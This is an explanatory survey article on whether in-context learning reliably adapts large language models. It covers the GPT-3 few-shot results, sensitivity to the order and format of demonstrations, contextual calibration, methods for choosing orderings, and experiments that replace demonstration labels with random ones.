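# Is In-Context Learning a Reliable Way to Adapt Large Language Models?

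## What is in-context learning, and what would make it reliable?

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to perform a task based on examples in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. For example, a user can give the model a few film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable, add an unlabelled one, and have the model label it. The method became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and it is still a common way to adapt a general model to a particular task. Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model when the method works and how much people should rely on it.

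### What a model does with a prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a longer answer, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities for a given text depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. Developers train the model by running it over enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training, the weights stay fixed, so every user works with the same ones and steers the model through the prompt, the text it has to continue.

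A few-shot prompt exploits this by making the answer to a problem the natural continuation of a pattern. Here is one for sentiment classification:

```
Review: The plot never drags and the cast is superb.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A warm, funny film from start to finish.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The jokes fall flat and the ending makes no sense.
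Sentiment: negative

Review: I expected little and left delighted.
Sentiment:
```

Each of the four completed pairs is a demonstration, and the word "positive" or "negative" is its label. The text ends where the fifth label should go. A model might then give "positive" a probability of, for example, 0.95 and "negative" 0.04, and the more probable label counts as its answer. A zero-shot prompt would replace the demonstrations with an instruction, such as "Classify this review as positive or negative". A many-shot prompt would have hundreds or thousands of demonstrations.

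In symbols, let x be the new review and y a candidate label. The model computes

p(y | demonstrations, x)

which is the probability of y given the demonstrations and x. The demonstrations are the pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, in the order in which they stand in the prompt. The weights fix the function p, and they are the same before, during and after the prediction. If a different set of demonstrations leads to a different answer, that is because the same network has processed different text.

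Fine-tuning changes p itself. A developer collects labelled examples, measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The result is a new function, p′(y | x), which needs no demonstrations. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, with in-context learning adapting behaviour through activations (the temporary values the network computes on the way to an answer) and fine-tuning adapting it through parameters (the weights). Because in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, the model retains nothing from the four demonstrations once they are removed from the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, likens this limitation to a loss of long-term memory.

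### GPT-3 and the appeal of the method

Before 2020, the usual way to get a good classifier was to fine-tune a model on thousands of labelled examples, often tens or hundreds of thousands, for each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets without fine-tuning it for any of them. They gave it an instruction alone, one demonstration, or as many demonstrations as would fit in its 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100.

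The best-known comparison used SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. With 32 demonstrations per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and GPT-3 needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to overtake it. GPT-3 had achieved a respectable score with a few dozen examples and no fine-tuning, though the best fine-tuned system of the time scored 89.0. Its results also varied widely by task. It scored 92.0 on choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, but 49.4, no better than chance, on judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

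In-context learning is appealing in practice because writing four demonstrations takes minutes and requires no training run or machine-learning staff. If the task changes, the user edits the prompt, so one copy of a model can serve any number of tasks. OpenAI advises developers to start zero-shot, then add a couple of examples, and fine-tune only if neither works.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

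The original GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text. Most people now use models with further training, and findings about in-context learning in one kind of model do not necessarily apply to the other.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it answers a plain request where a base model might continue with more requests. This fine-tuning also changes how the model responds to demonstrations. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models demonstrations with flipped labels, in which "positive" consistently marked hostile reviews and "negative" marked kind ones. Google's base model PaLM could end up giving the flipped labels more often than the true ones. Its instruction-tuned counterpart, Flan-PaLM, never gave the flipped labels more often than chance, even when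 every demonstration had one.

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers had a base model attempt each problem 16 times, scored the attempts by whether the final answer was correct and in the required format, and adjusted the weights to make attempts that scored above the group's average more probable. They did not prescribe how the model should reason. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To make DeepSeek-R1, the developers started again from the same base model, fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and then alternated reward-based training with more fine-tuning.

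Demonstrations have had opposite effects on reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues gave models worked solutions to similar problems before hard mathematics and science questions, and all five of the small and mid-sized reasoning models they tested did worse than with no demonstrations. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the full-size DeepSeek-R1 improved from 76.77% zero-shot to 91.29% with 30 demonstrations when rating the sentiment of Amazon reviews on a five-level scale. The two studies used different tasks, demonstrations and model sizes, so neither refutes the other, but together they rule out a single verdict on whether demonstrations help reasoning models.

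### Four questions about reliability

"Does in-context learning work?" combines at least four questions. Is it accurate? Is it stable, meaning that results don't change with details irrelevant to the task, such as the order of the demonstrations? Does its performance hold under distribution shift, when the inputs differ in kind from those in the demonstrations? And is it learning, meaning that the model acquires something new from the demonstrations?

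Rearranging the demonstrations in a prompt can change individual answers without changing overall accuracy. Suppose a film distributor runs the prompt above on 100 new reviews, half of them favourable, and gets 92 right. She then rearranges the four demonstrations and runs the same reviews again. She gets 92 right again, but the eight mistakes fall on eight other reviews, so 16 of the 100 answers have changed. This may not matter if she only wants to know what share of reviewers liked the film, but it does matter if each answer decides whether a reviewer receives an invitation.

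Next she tries the prompt on reviews of kettles and toasters, where praise sounds like "boils fast, no fuss", and gets 70 right. The method was accurate on film reviews but much less accurate on a different kind of review. Finally she returns to the film reviews, deletes the demonstrations, leaving only a one-line instruction, and gets 91 right. The demonstrations had added almost nothing to her earlier score of 92, which reflected what the model could already do.

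Conversely, a model can be stable, or learn from its demonstrations, without being accurate. A model that answered "positive" to every review would be perfectly stable, but it would be right only half the time if half the reviews were positive. And if demonstrations raised a model's accuracy from 50% to 70% on an arbitrary rule that nobody could have guessed, the model would have learned something but would still be too inaccurate to use.

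Real measurements show similar gaps. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing four demonstrations. On SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 94.53% to 95.99% when it answered directly, so the demonstrations added only about 1.5 points. The much smaller Qwen3-8B gained far more on a harder task, detecting irony in tweets, where its accuracy rose from 49.13% to 61.73%. But its accuracy fell from 80.16% to 77.20% on sorting questions by the type of answer they call for.

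As for stability, *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that adding text irrelevant to the task changed GPT-5.5's overall accuracy on whole benchmarks by at most 0.9% in either direction. But performance dropped sharply on some questions and rose on others, and these changes largely cancelled out. The added text was not a set of demonstrations, so the study does not measure how sensitive GPT-5.5 is to the order of demonstrations. It does show that, even in a strong recent model, steady average accuracy is poor evidence that individual answers are steady.

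The question about learning bears on the other three because its answer affects where one should expect problems. If demonstrations can only point to tasks the model already knows, a good score on film reviews gives little reason to expect good results on a company's private filing scheme, however many examples of the scheme the prompt includes.

### Task recognition and task learning

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) made this question testable by separating two ways demonstrations might help.

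Task recognition means using the demonstrations to identify a task the model already knows from training. The sight of several film reviews, together with the words "positive" and "negative", is enough to suggest sentiment classification, and the model can then rely on what it knows about sentiment. Which label stands beside which review makes no difference. Formally, if only task recognition is at work, then

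p(y | pairs, x) = p(y | inputs, labels, x)

where "inputs" and "labels" stand for the two collections taken separately, with no record of which belongs to which. A demonstration like "The movie is great. The sentiment is negative" would do as well as a correct one.

Task learning means acquiring from the demonstrations an input-to-output rule that the model did not already favour. Here the information lies in how inputs are paired with labels, so the equation fails. Flipped labels require task learning because the correct rule is the reverse of the familiar one. Arbitrary labels require it too. If "foo" replaces "positive" and "bar" replaces "negative" throughout the sample prompt, the labels themselves no longer indicate which one goes with praise.

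With an ordinary prompt and correct labels, task recognition and task learning lead to the same answer, so a high score does not show which one the model used. Many experiments in this field therefore change the labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. A model that handles labels such as "foo" and "bar" may be mapping the new pattern onto a concept from training, in which case apparent task learning would be an advanced kind of recognition.

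### The two opposed views

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues describe a field divided between those who attribute in-context learning to memorising vast amounts of data and those who think models develop a genuine symbolic algorithm. The disagreement is real, though most researchers hold less extreme views.

The case for learning starts from tasks that a model mostly fails at without demonstrations. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 words with a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked it to restore the originals. It restored 8.26% of them zero-shot, 45.4% with one demonstration and 67.2% in the few-shot setting. Such text is probably rare on the web, although Brown and colleagues could not confirm that the training data contained none. Proponents add that learning means getting better at a task through examples, whether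 or not the improvement is permanent or stored in the weights. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) grants that in-context learning mathematically satisfies the definition of learning. On the proponents' view, the weights hold a general procedure for working out rules from examples, and the prompt supplies the examples.

Those who disagree reply that the procedure and everything it can do came from training. In an interview for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, the researcher Sewon Min defined learning as gaining an intrinsic ability that the model lacked before. By that standard, learning requires changes to the weights, and demonstrations only help to locate abilities already present. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed that the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They proved that, under mild further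 conditions, a model with frozen weights can master those tasks efficiently from demonstrations, and they concluded that in this setting the model is identifying the task more than learning it.

Experiments with unfamiliar material give further reason for scepticism. De Wynter accepts the definition, but found in a large set of tests that models generalised poorly to unseen tasks and relied on regularities in the prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that even the best reasoning models they tried could not reliably use novel patterns from the prompt.

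The two views lead to different predictions about a task unlike any in the training text. If the weights hold a general procedure for learning from examples, a capable model given enough demonstrations should follow an unfamiliar rule and keep following it when the inputs change. If demonstrations only help the model find what it already learned in training, it should become inaccurate as tasks approach the limits of what the training data covers, and more demonstrations should do little to extend the range of tasks it can handle.

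## How much do results change with the order, choice and format of the demonstrations?

Reordering the demonstrations in a prompt, or changing the punctuation around them, doesn't change the task, so a stable method should give the same labels. Using different demonstrations can reasonably change some labels, because new examples carry new information, but someone who picks four film reviews at random would still hope that another four would work about as well. The first researchers to check found that these choices could determine whether the method worked at all.

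### The early measurements

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights. They drew ten sets of four demonstrations from SST-2, the film-review dataset, and ran each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With only two demonstrations, a negative review followed by a positive one scored 88.5%, while the same two reviews in reverse order scored 51.3%.

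Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested 24 orderings of the demonstrations on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with between 0.1 and 175 billion weights. Larger models were generally less sensitive to order, but the improvement was uneven across tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation of accuracy (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 points on Subj, where the model has to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. An ordering that worked well on one model also did not reliably work on another. One ordering scored 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and 51.6% on the 0.8-billion-weight version. The accuracy rankings of the 24 orderings on the 2.7-billion-weight and 175-billion-weight versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05, which is practically none.

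Format also affects results. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and changed only details such as capital letters, colons, spacing and option numbering. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. On a task that asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the version with colons must have steered the model towards wrong labels.

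Testing only ten formats understates the gap between the best and worst scores, because a larger sample usually includes more extreme results. With 320 formats and one demonstration, LLaMA-2-70B had a median gap of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. The same search on GPT-3.5 gave a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The choice of format can also change which model scores higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, the other model led by at least two points under a second format 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range across formats instead of a single score, although they accept that a developer who has found one format that works can keep using it.

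### Three biases behind the swings

Lu and colleagues found that most of their failing orderings produced very lopsided predictions, which explains the accuracies near 50%. Zhao and colleagues identified three biases that can make predictions lopsided.

Majority label bias is a tendency to repeat the most frequent answer in the prompt. It also affects tasks with open-ended answers. On a fact-retrieval test with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the small GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four in the prompt, although only 24.7% of the correct answers did. The bias explains why one demonstration can be worse than none, since the model tends to give that demonstration's label to every input. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one.

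Recency bias makes a model favour answers near the end of the prompt, and it can do so even when most of the demonstrations have a different answer. After three positive demonstrations and one final negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. This bias makes order matter because reordering the demonstrations can change which label comes last.

Common token bias comes from the training text, not the prompt. Some label names appear much more often than others in ordinary writing, so the model starts out more likely to produce them. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the dataset has equal numbers of both. This bias is one reason the wording of the labels affects the score.

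All three biases tend to shift the probabilities in the same direction for every input, so the probabilities can still separate the inputs by label. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 ranked the reviews well but called far too many positive under the usual rule of choosing whichever label has a probability above 0.5. Raising the threshold for "positive" to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

### Contextual calibration

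Finding the best threshold directly would take labelled examples, which a user of in-context learning may not have. Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the shift without them. The user keeps the demonstrations as they are and puts a meaningless text, such as "N/A", where the new review would go. An unbiased model should be undecided about it, so any preference it shows is an estimate of the bias that this particular prompt creates. The user then divides each label's probability by the probability that the label received for "N/A":

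q(y) ∝ p(y | demonstrations, x) / p(y | demonstrations, "N/A")

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "N/A" a probability of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and gives a new review 0.6 and 0.4. Without calibration the label is "positive". With it, the calculation runs:

```
positive:  0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857
negative:  0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333
sum                  = 2.190

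positive:  0.857 / 2.190 = 0.39
negative:  1.333 / 2.190 = 0.61
```

The label is now "negative", because the review's score for positive, 0.6, is lower than the score for "N/A", 0.7. With two labels, the procedure amounts to moving the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to the "N/A" score.

Calibration raised accuracy substantially on tasks where the model was heavily biased. With four demonstrations on AG News, a set of news stories sorted into four topics, the accuracy of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and its standard deviation across different sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On SST-2, the same model was already at 93.6% and gained only 0.7 points. Calibration did not always make results steadier. On TREC, a question-sorting task, the small GPT-3 improved from 25.8% to 38.6%, but its standard deviation rose from 11.5 to 13.2 points.

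The weakness of calibration is that its estimate of the bias depends on which meaningless text the user picks. In one test on SST-2 with a single demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the meaningless text was "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with random typing. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three such texts to reduce this dependence. When Lu and colleagues applied calibration to every ordering of two-demonstration prompts on GPT-2, accuracy rose a great deal but still varied widely between orderings.

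Later methods estimate the correction differently. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) compared its own method with contextual calibration on BLOOM, a large open model. With four demonstrations, average accuracy was 71.7% without calibration, 75.9% with contextual calibration and 78.5% with prototypical calibration. Contextual calibration slightly lowered accuracy on some datasets. All these methods need the label probabilities, so they suit a classifier that answers with one word much better than a reasoning model that writes several pages before answering.

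### Typical spreads in newer models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effects of the order and choice of demonstrations. They tested 15 models, mostly open ones with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, plus GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. For each model and dataset, they drew 10 sets of demonstrations, arranged each set in 10 orders, and measured accuracy on the same 500 test items. They measured the effect of order by the standard deviation of accuracy across the orders of a single set, and the effect of choice by the standard deviation across sets in the same order. To make orders comparable between sets, they first arranged every set alphabetically (grouped by label in classification tasks) and then applied the same rearrangements to each.

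The standard deviation averaged 1.97 percentage points when the order of the demonstrations changed and 2.25 when the choice of demonstrations changed. Choosing entirely different demonstrations therefore had only about 14% more effect than reordering the same ones. The two effects were almost equal on classification tasks, but choice mattered clearly more on the generation tasks, where the model solves mathematics problems.

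The 2-point figure can't be compared directly with the 39 points between Zhao and colleagues' best and worst orderings, because a standard deviation describes a typical departure from the average, while a best-to-worst gap depends on the two most extreme cases. If accuracies followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 24 orderings would on average beat the worst by about 8 points. Lu and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison, since they also published standard deviations, which were 10.7 points on SST-2 and 4.8 on AG News for the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3. Li and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 2.7 points from order on AG News. The comparison is still rough, because Lu and colleagues used two demonstrations on that dataset and Li and colleagues used eight, but it suggests a real improvement over small models of the GPT-3 era. Improvement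 over the largest one is less clear, since its standard deviation on AG News was already 1.7 points.

For some models and datasets, order had a much larger effect than the 2-point average. With Google's Gemma-3-27B, the effect was below 1 point on five of seven datasets but 5.3 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-5-nano varied by about 1 point on grade-school mathematics and 6.1 on DBPedia. Llama-3.1-8B varied the most on DBPedia, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Its accuracy there averaged 32.6% over the orderings but reached 64.3% with the best one, so someone who tried a single ordering might have concluded that the model could not do the task.

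Larger models within a family were usually less sensitive to order. Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, so their figures describe small and mid-sized models and do not show how much order matters in the strongest ones.

### Variation between runs of the same prompt

Some of the difference in results between two orderings might have appeared without any reordering, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Software often picks tokens partly at random, and even with that randomness turned off, small numerical differences in the hardware can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. To tell how much of the difference is due to order, researchers need to know how much results vary when the same prompt is repeated.

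Li and colleagues report no repeated runs of an identical prompt, so their figures include whatever variation of this kind there was. A hypothetical case shows how much that could matter. Independent sources of variation add up as squares:

(observed spread)² ≈ (spread from order)² + (spread between identical runs)²

If the observed standard deviation were 2.3 points and identical runs varied by 1.5, order would account for about 1.7 points (the square root of 2.3² − 1.5²). The correction would probably be negligible for an open model that always picks the most probable token. It could be larger for reasoning models, which usually run with some randomness. In Li and colleagues' results, the two models most sensitive to order were small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and GPT-5-nano was fourth. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of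 these models' variation was due to order.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, measured how answers vary across repeated runs, though on prompts without demonstrations. They put each question from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times with the randomness setting at zero, and the answers still varied. They also compared a polite request ("Please answer the following question") with a command ("I order you to answer the following question"). The wording changed GPT-4o's success rate on single questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole set. With 100 runs per question, run-to-run noise can't explain differences that large, although the published examples are the ten most extreme in each direction.

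### When the scoring rule creates the instability

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from how researchers scored the answers.

Likelihood scoring, a common rule, compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and records the highest, without letting the model write an answer. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model chooses it under a template that ends with "Answer:". Another template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B". A model that follows this instruction will put nearly all its probability on "I", perhaps 0.98, and very little on the letters, such as 0.004 on A and 0.003 on B. The scorer records A and marks the model wrong, although the model would have written B. Rigid text matching can fail in a similar way. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model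 writes "Fifty years", a rule that counts shared words gives half marks. In both cases, the new template changes how the model phrases its answer, and the score falls although the answer is the same.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each benchmark. They scored the answers both with the usual rules and with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's score under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates; 1.7 would fit.) The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent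 across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Better models are not the whole reason for the improvement, because Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, showed the same pattern, with its standard deviation falling from 14.1 points to 1.8.

Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points when the output had to begin with the expected answer, compared with 11% when they ranked the valid answers by probability.

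The human check in Hua and colleagues' study supports their claim about averages more than any claim about individual answers. Three students marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Whether an answer was marked correct depended on the template for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. An average can stay steady while many answers change, as happened when researchers added irrelevant text to GPT-5.5's prompts.

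The study also has little bearing on the order of demonstrations. Its multiple-choice prompts contained none. Only the prompts for MATH, a set of competition problems, had demonstrations, and there the researchers changed which ones appeared along with the wording of the template, but never shuffled a fixed set. Hua and colleagues' explanation, that the model answered correctly and the scorer missed it, also does not fit the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues described. When a prompt ends with "Sentiment:" after four completed examples, the next token is the label. A model with recency bias would write "negative" under a favourable review, which any human or AI judge would mark wrong. Hua and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to distrust large gaps between templates, especially in prompts without demonstrations, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the effects of order.

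### What studies from 2026 find

Newer work still finds that order affects results. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling twelve demonstrations left the average margin between the labels unchanged, but moved the margin by more than one nat on half of the individual prompts. A change of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which is enough to turn a probability of 50% into 73%. The paper traces the movement to components that read labels from earlier in the prompt and give more weight to later ones. Other components, which the paper calls brakes, cancel this preference on average. When the researchers disabled 24 of the brakes, the model favoured whichever label came last. Recency bias thus seems to persist inside these models, and the brakes offset it less well on individual prompts than on average.

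The effect of order also depends on the number of demonstrations and the type of task. In classification, order matters less as demonstrations are added, and de Wynter likewise found that it matters little when there are many. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reproduced this result, then tested demonstrations that include worked reasoning. Accuracy on reasoning tasks remained unstable across five random orders of the same demonstrations, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The paper argues that order matters here because a sequence of worked solutions acts more like a course of instruction than a reference list. The instability is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out simpler ones, such as a confusing solution reducing accuracy more in some positions than in others.

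Order can matter in prompts without demonstrations too. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found that models did worse on multiple-choice prompts when the background passage came after the question and options than when it came before them. Most language models process text from left to right, so if the options come before the passage, the model has to encode them without any information from it. This order effect comes from the architecture, and a more lenient scoring rule would not remove it.

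Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, partly test the scoring argument, because they used a model to judge all the answers. They took 12,000 instructions without demonstrations and had one model rewrite each in ten ways. A second model (Qwen-plus) answered all 132,000 versions, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Scores still varied between versions of the same instruction, so a lenient judge does not remove all sensitivity. However, some of the rewrites added typing errors, vague qualifications or unrelated background, and a vaguer request may deserve a different answer. Scores varied less where the average was high, but this may be partly arithmetical, because scores close to 100 have little room to vary.

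Demonstrations may make a model less sensitive to wording. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models. They broke down each model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, and measured how much these contributions changed when only the template did. The contributions changed considerably less with few-shot prompts than with zero-shot ones, and they also changed less in larger models and in instruction-tuned models. Even when the final answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important contributions in their case studies were unstable. This need not matter to a user who sees only the answer, but it suggests that some unchanged answers were close to changing.

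### Choosing an order

If order matters, one can search for a good ordering, but the number of candidates makes this difficult. Eight demonstrations have 40,320 orderings, and sixteen have about 21 trillion.

Lu and colleagues wanted a method that needed no labelled examples beyond the demonstrations. They had the model itself generate new inputs in the style of the demonstrations, and then labelled these inputs under each candidate ordering. Since bad orderings tend to give one label to everything, they preferred orderings with varied predictions, which they measured by entropy:

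entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of inputs that receive label v. The entropy is 0.69 if an ordering leads the model to split the inputs evenly between two labels, and 0.20 if the model labels 95% of them positive. Keeping the four highest-scoring orderings out of 24 raised accuracy by an average of 13% (relative) across eleven tasks. For the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 66.8% to 81.8%. The largest GPT-3 stayed at 93.9% because it did not have this problem on SST-2. The method assumes that the real labels are fairly balanced. On a task such as fraud detection, where nearly every case should get the same label, it would favour the wrong orderings.

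A user with spare labelled examples can try many orderings and keep the best. Li and colleagues did this with up to 128 orderings. In classification, trying 16 to 32 reached over 98% of the best ordering's accuracy, and about 250 labelled examples were enough to pick the best one. The benefit over an average ordering varied. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 63.7% for Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia, and from 58.9% to 61.3% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For Gemma-7B on DBPedia, it fell from 84.7% to 83.8%.

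The best orderings did not transfer between datasets. The best ordering for MATH averaged 40.0% on GSM8K, the same as a random ordering, compared with 43.9% for GSM8K's own best. In these two datasets, an "ordering" was a rearrangement of alphabetically sorted problems, and there is little reason why putting the alphabetically third problem first should help in both. Still, the result rules out a universally good arrangement of positions, so a user has to repeat the search for each task.

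Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, made the search more efficient by learning which demonstrations belong early. Each demonstration i has a score θᵢ. The method builds an ordering one place at a time, drawing each demonstration from those remaining with probability proportional to exp(θᵢ). It tests a batch of orderings on labelled examples, keeps the best fifth, adjusts the scores to make similar orderings more probable, and repeats. A variant combines four sets of scores so it can represent several kinds of good ordering. The table gives average accuracy over five classification tasks, in per cent.

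| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, 4 demonstrations | Qwen2.5-7B, 32 demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B, 4 demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 71.24 | 74.25 | 70.71 | 76.29 |
| Entropy method | 71.15 | 74.04 | 71.71 | 77.18 |
| Best of random orderings | 73.59 | 75.95 | 73.31 | 78.03 |
| Learned ordering, four sets of scores | 74.08 | 76.77 | 73.53 | 79.92 |

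The entropy method, which helped GPT-2 a lot, did not help Qwen and improved Llama's results by about one point. Random search achieved most of the available gain when there were only 24 possible orderings, and the learned method added more as that number grew. Much of the learned method's benefit came from one task, Subj. With 16 demonstrations, it raised Qwen's accuracy on Subj from 76.55% to 85.17%, but its gain on film reviews was negligible. Batorski and Swoboda tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and their method needs labelled data for every task. Lu and colleagues had already objected that few-shot prompting is meant for users who don't have a stock of labelled examples.

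### Rewriting prompts and training for stability

The best prompt can also differ from one input to another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested this for instruction wording in four models. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example, so a wording that helped on one input hurt on another. On some tasks the share was above 70%. In such cases, searching for the wording with the highest average score leaves most of the variation in place.

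One alternative is to make each request more specific. Xie and colleagues built a tool that rewrites prompts to use technical terms and explicit instructions, for example turning "fix the code" into a request to debug it against syntax standards. It cut the variation in scores on coding tasks by 40.7% without lowering the average. Another alternative is to ask the same question in several wordings and combine the answers, but this multiplies the computation needed for each prediction.

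Sadrieh instead changed the training. Developers often fine-tune a model on several wordings of each instruction, hoping to make it less sensitive to the differences. But for 57% of the trainable weights, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment. For each weight, one of his two methods keeps only the adjustments in the direction shared by most wordings. When all of a model's weights were trained, his methods nearly halved the variance on individual examples with little loss of accuracy. Training on more wordings without these methods gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variance.

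## Do models learn from the labels in the demonstrations?

Tests of order and format measure stability but reveal little about whether a model learns from its demonstrations. To test that, researchers change the labels. The sentiment prompt from the first section shows the model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible, how to lay out the answer, and which label belongs to which review. Only the pairing of reviews with labels can teach a new rule. The table shows three ways to change that pairing while keeping the reviews and the layout the same.

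| Review in the prompt | Correct | Random | Flipped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot never drags and the cast is superb. | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| A warm, funny film from start to finish. | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| The jokes fall flat and the ending makes no sense. | negative | negative | positive | bar |
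| *Answer the pairing implies for "I expected little and left delighted."* | positive | none | negative | foo |

### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reported the experiment that started the dispute. The researchers tested six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and scored each in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the review. The channel method puts each candidate label first and picks the one that makes the review most probable. The tests covered 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, although the two largest models were tested on only six of these datasets. Each prompt usually contained 16 demonstrations.

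Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still generally beat prompts with no demonstrations. Even labels that were all wrong often did little damage. With these labels, MetaICL, a small model with extra training on in-context learning, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit in multiple choice, but its performance in classification fell by nearly 10%.

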